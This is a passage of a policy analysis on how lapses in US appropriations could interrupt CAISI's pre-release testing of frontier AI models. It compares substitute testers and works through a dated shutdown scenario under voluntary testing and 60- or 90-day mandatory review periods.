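Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest substitute for CAISI. It is a government tester with no commercial stake in the models, it does not depend on the US Congress, and Anthropic has given both institutes access to its systems. According to ABC News, CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which would therefore be roughly $80 million.

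However, the British institute answers to the British government. It can share a warning with the US government, but it can't freely use US classified information or decide what US agencies should examine first. American companies also have no general duty to give it models to test.

Other US agencies have classified knowledge that they could use to test models. The nuclear weapons laboratories could judge whether a model reveals sensitive information about weapons design, and the National Security Agency could judge how well a model can break into protected networks. Some of their staff would probably keep working in a shutdown because they have national security duties. But these agencies have other jobs, and a company that normally deals with CAISI may have no arrangement for giving them an unreleased model at short notice.

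Other testers can fill much of the gap when CAISI pauses its work. A six-week pause would be much less dangerous if the developer and a British evaluator had both tested a model than if nobody outside the company had examined it. CAISI would be hardest to replace for tests that combine early access, classified information and direct contact with US officials. Nobody has published enough about CAISI's private work to show how many of its tests combine all three.

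### Why the calendar may not be the main constraint

One argument is that CAISI needs so little money that the government could keep it running through a continuing resolution or a shutdown. On this view, if officials let testing stop anyway, they do so because they have other priorities, not because they lack a budget.

Events in 2026 support this view. The center lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports while NIST had a regular appropriation.

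The center also has little authority, even with steady funding, because its testing is voluntary. Representative Obernolte is working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft bill that would set rules for frontier model safety and establish CAISI permanently in law. Roll Call reports that the bill would also override many state AI laws, which could make it harder to pass.

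Policymakers and AI companies also widely agree that the center needs more money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. The House Science Committee approved the CAISI bill on the same day as bills that would have NIST track AI flaws and develop ways of documenting models. NIST might have to find specialists for that work from the same small pool.

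The center's independence and the publication of its findings are concerns whether or not Congress passes the CJS bill on time. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that closer ties to the President could bring the center more attention and funding.

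This reply is convincing about CRs but less so about shutdowns. NIST's leaders can protect CAISI on their own under a CR, but in a shutdown they would need a legal basis for continuing its work, however little it cost.

CAISI's small size also makes it easier to disrupt. A large laboratory could recall a few people for an urgent test and still choose among specialists. CAISI may have only one or two people who know a particular set of tests, and the test could fail if one of them took another job during the furlough. Budget gaps are therefore best seen as an occasional risk on top of permanent weaknesses. More authority would reduce some of these weaknesses but could also make a shutdown more disruptive.

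### One release under voluntary and mandatory testing

Amodei's proposal, as Lifland quotes it, would bar a developer for 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable model to improve future models. This wait is separate from the proposal's mandatory testing and government power to block releases. Congress could, however, use the shorter period for a review and bar developers from releasing a model until 60 days had passed.

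Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 December 2026 and wants to release it on 4 January 2027. CAISI's testers are busy with another model until 14 December. Congress misses the 11 December deadline, and NIST's funding lapses for 43 days, until 23 January. CAISI has no other money for the test, and the Commerce Department does not treat it as emergency work.

| Date | Voluntary testing | 60-day review, clock keeps running | 60-day review, clock stops |
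|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Developer offers access | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| 11 December | Test not yet begun | Day 11 | Day 11 |
| 12 December | Lapse begins | Clock runs without staff | Clock stops |
| 14 December | CAISI misses its planned start | Day 14 | Still day 11 |
| 4 January 2027 | **Release without a CAISI test** | Release not allowed | Release not allowed |
| 24 January | Funding is back | Day 55 | Day 12 |
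| 25 January | Staff return; test can begin | Day 56 | Day 13 |
| 30 January | Test continues | **Earliest release** | Day 18 |
| 7 February | Two-week test ends | – | Day 26 |
| 14 March | – | – | **Earliest release** |

Under voluntary testing, the developer releases the model on schedule without CAISI's test. CAISI can examine it after reopening, but would finish 34 days after the release. If CAISI then found a serious flaw, the developer could add safeguards for its own customers. If the developer had also published the model's weights, people who had already downloaded them could run the model without those safeguards.

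If the review clock keeps running during the lapse, the developer can release the model on 30 January, even though the agency has had staff for only 17 of the 60 days. The 43-day lapse takes up 72% of the review. The 17 staffed days include 14 working days, which might be enough for one standard test but would leave little time to investigate a strange result or check the developer's repairs. The same lapse would take up 48% of a 90-day review, leaving 47 days.

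If the review clock stops during the shutdown, the agency gets its full 60 days and the developer waits until 14 March, 43 days longer than it would have without the shutdown. With a 90-day review, the earliest release would move from 1 March to 13 April. A dispute in Congress unrelated to AI would therefore delay a company even if its model were safe, and foreign competitors outside the rules could use the time to catch up.

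The law would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counted as approval and the review period kept running during a shutdown, a developer could release an untested model, much as it can under voluntary testing. If the developer needed a written decision, the deadline would matter less, because the model could not be released until officials had returned and signed the decision. If the law did not address funding lapses, lawyers would have to settle these questions during a shutdown.

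Congress could reduce the risk by funding reviews with developers' fees that remain available during a lapse in appropriations, which would exempt the staff from furlough. It could also let private testers do the work, as Amodei suggests. They could keep testing during a shutdown, but a furloughed official might still have to license them, receive their findings or approve a model's release.

Amodei's proposed waiting period itself would restrict what a developer may do with a model, and it would end on a fixed date whether or not an agency was open. The proposal lets a qualified agency extend the wait substantially, but furloughed officials could not use that power. Anthropic's own version lasts only 14 days for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A shutdown as long as the one in 2025 could begin before such a wait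 and end four weeks after it.
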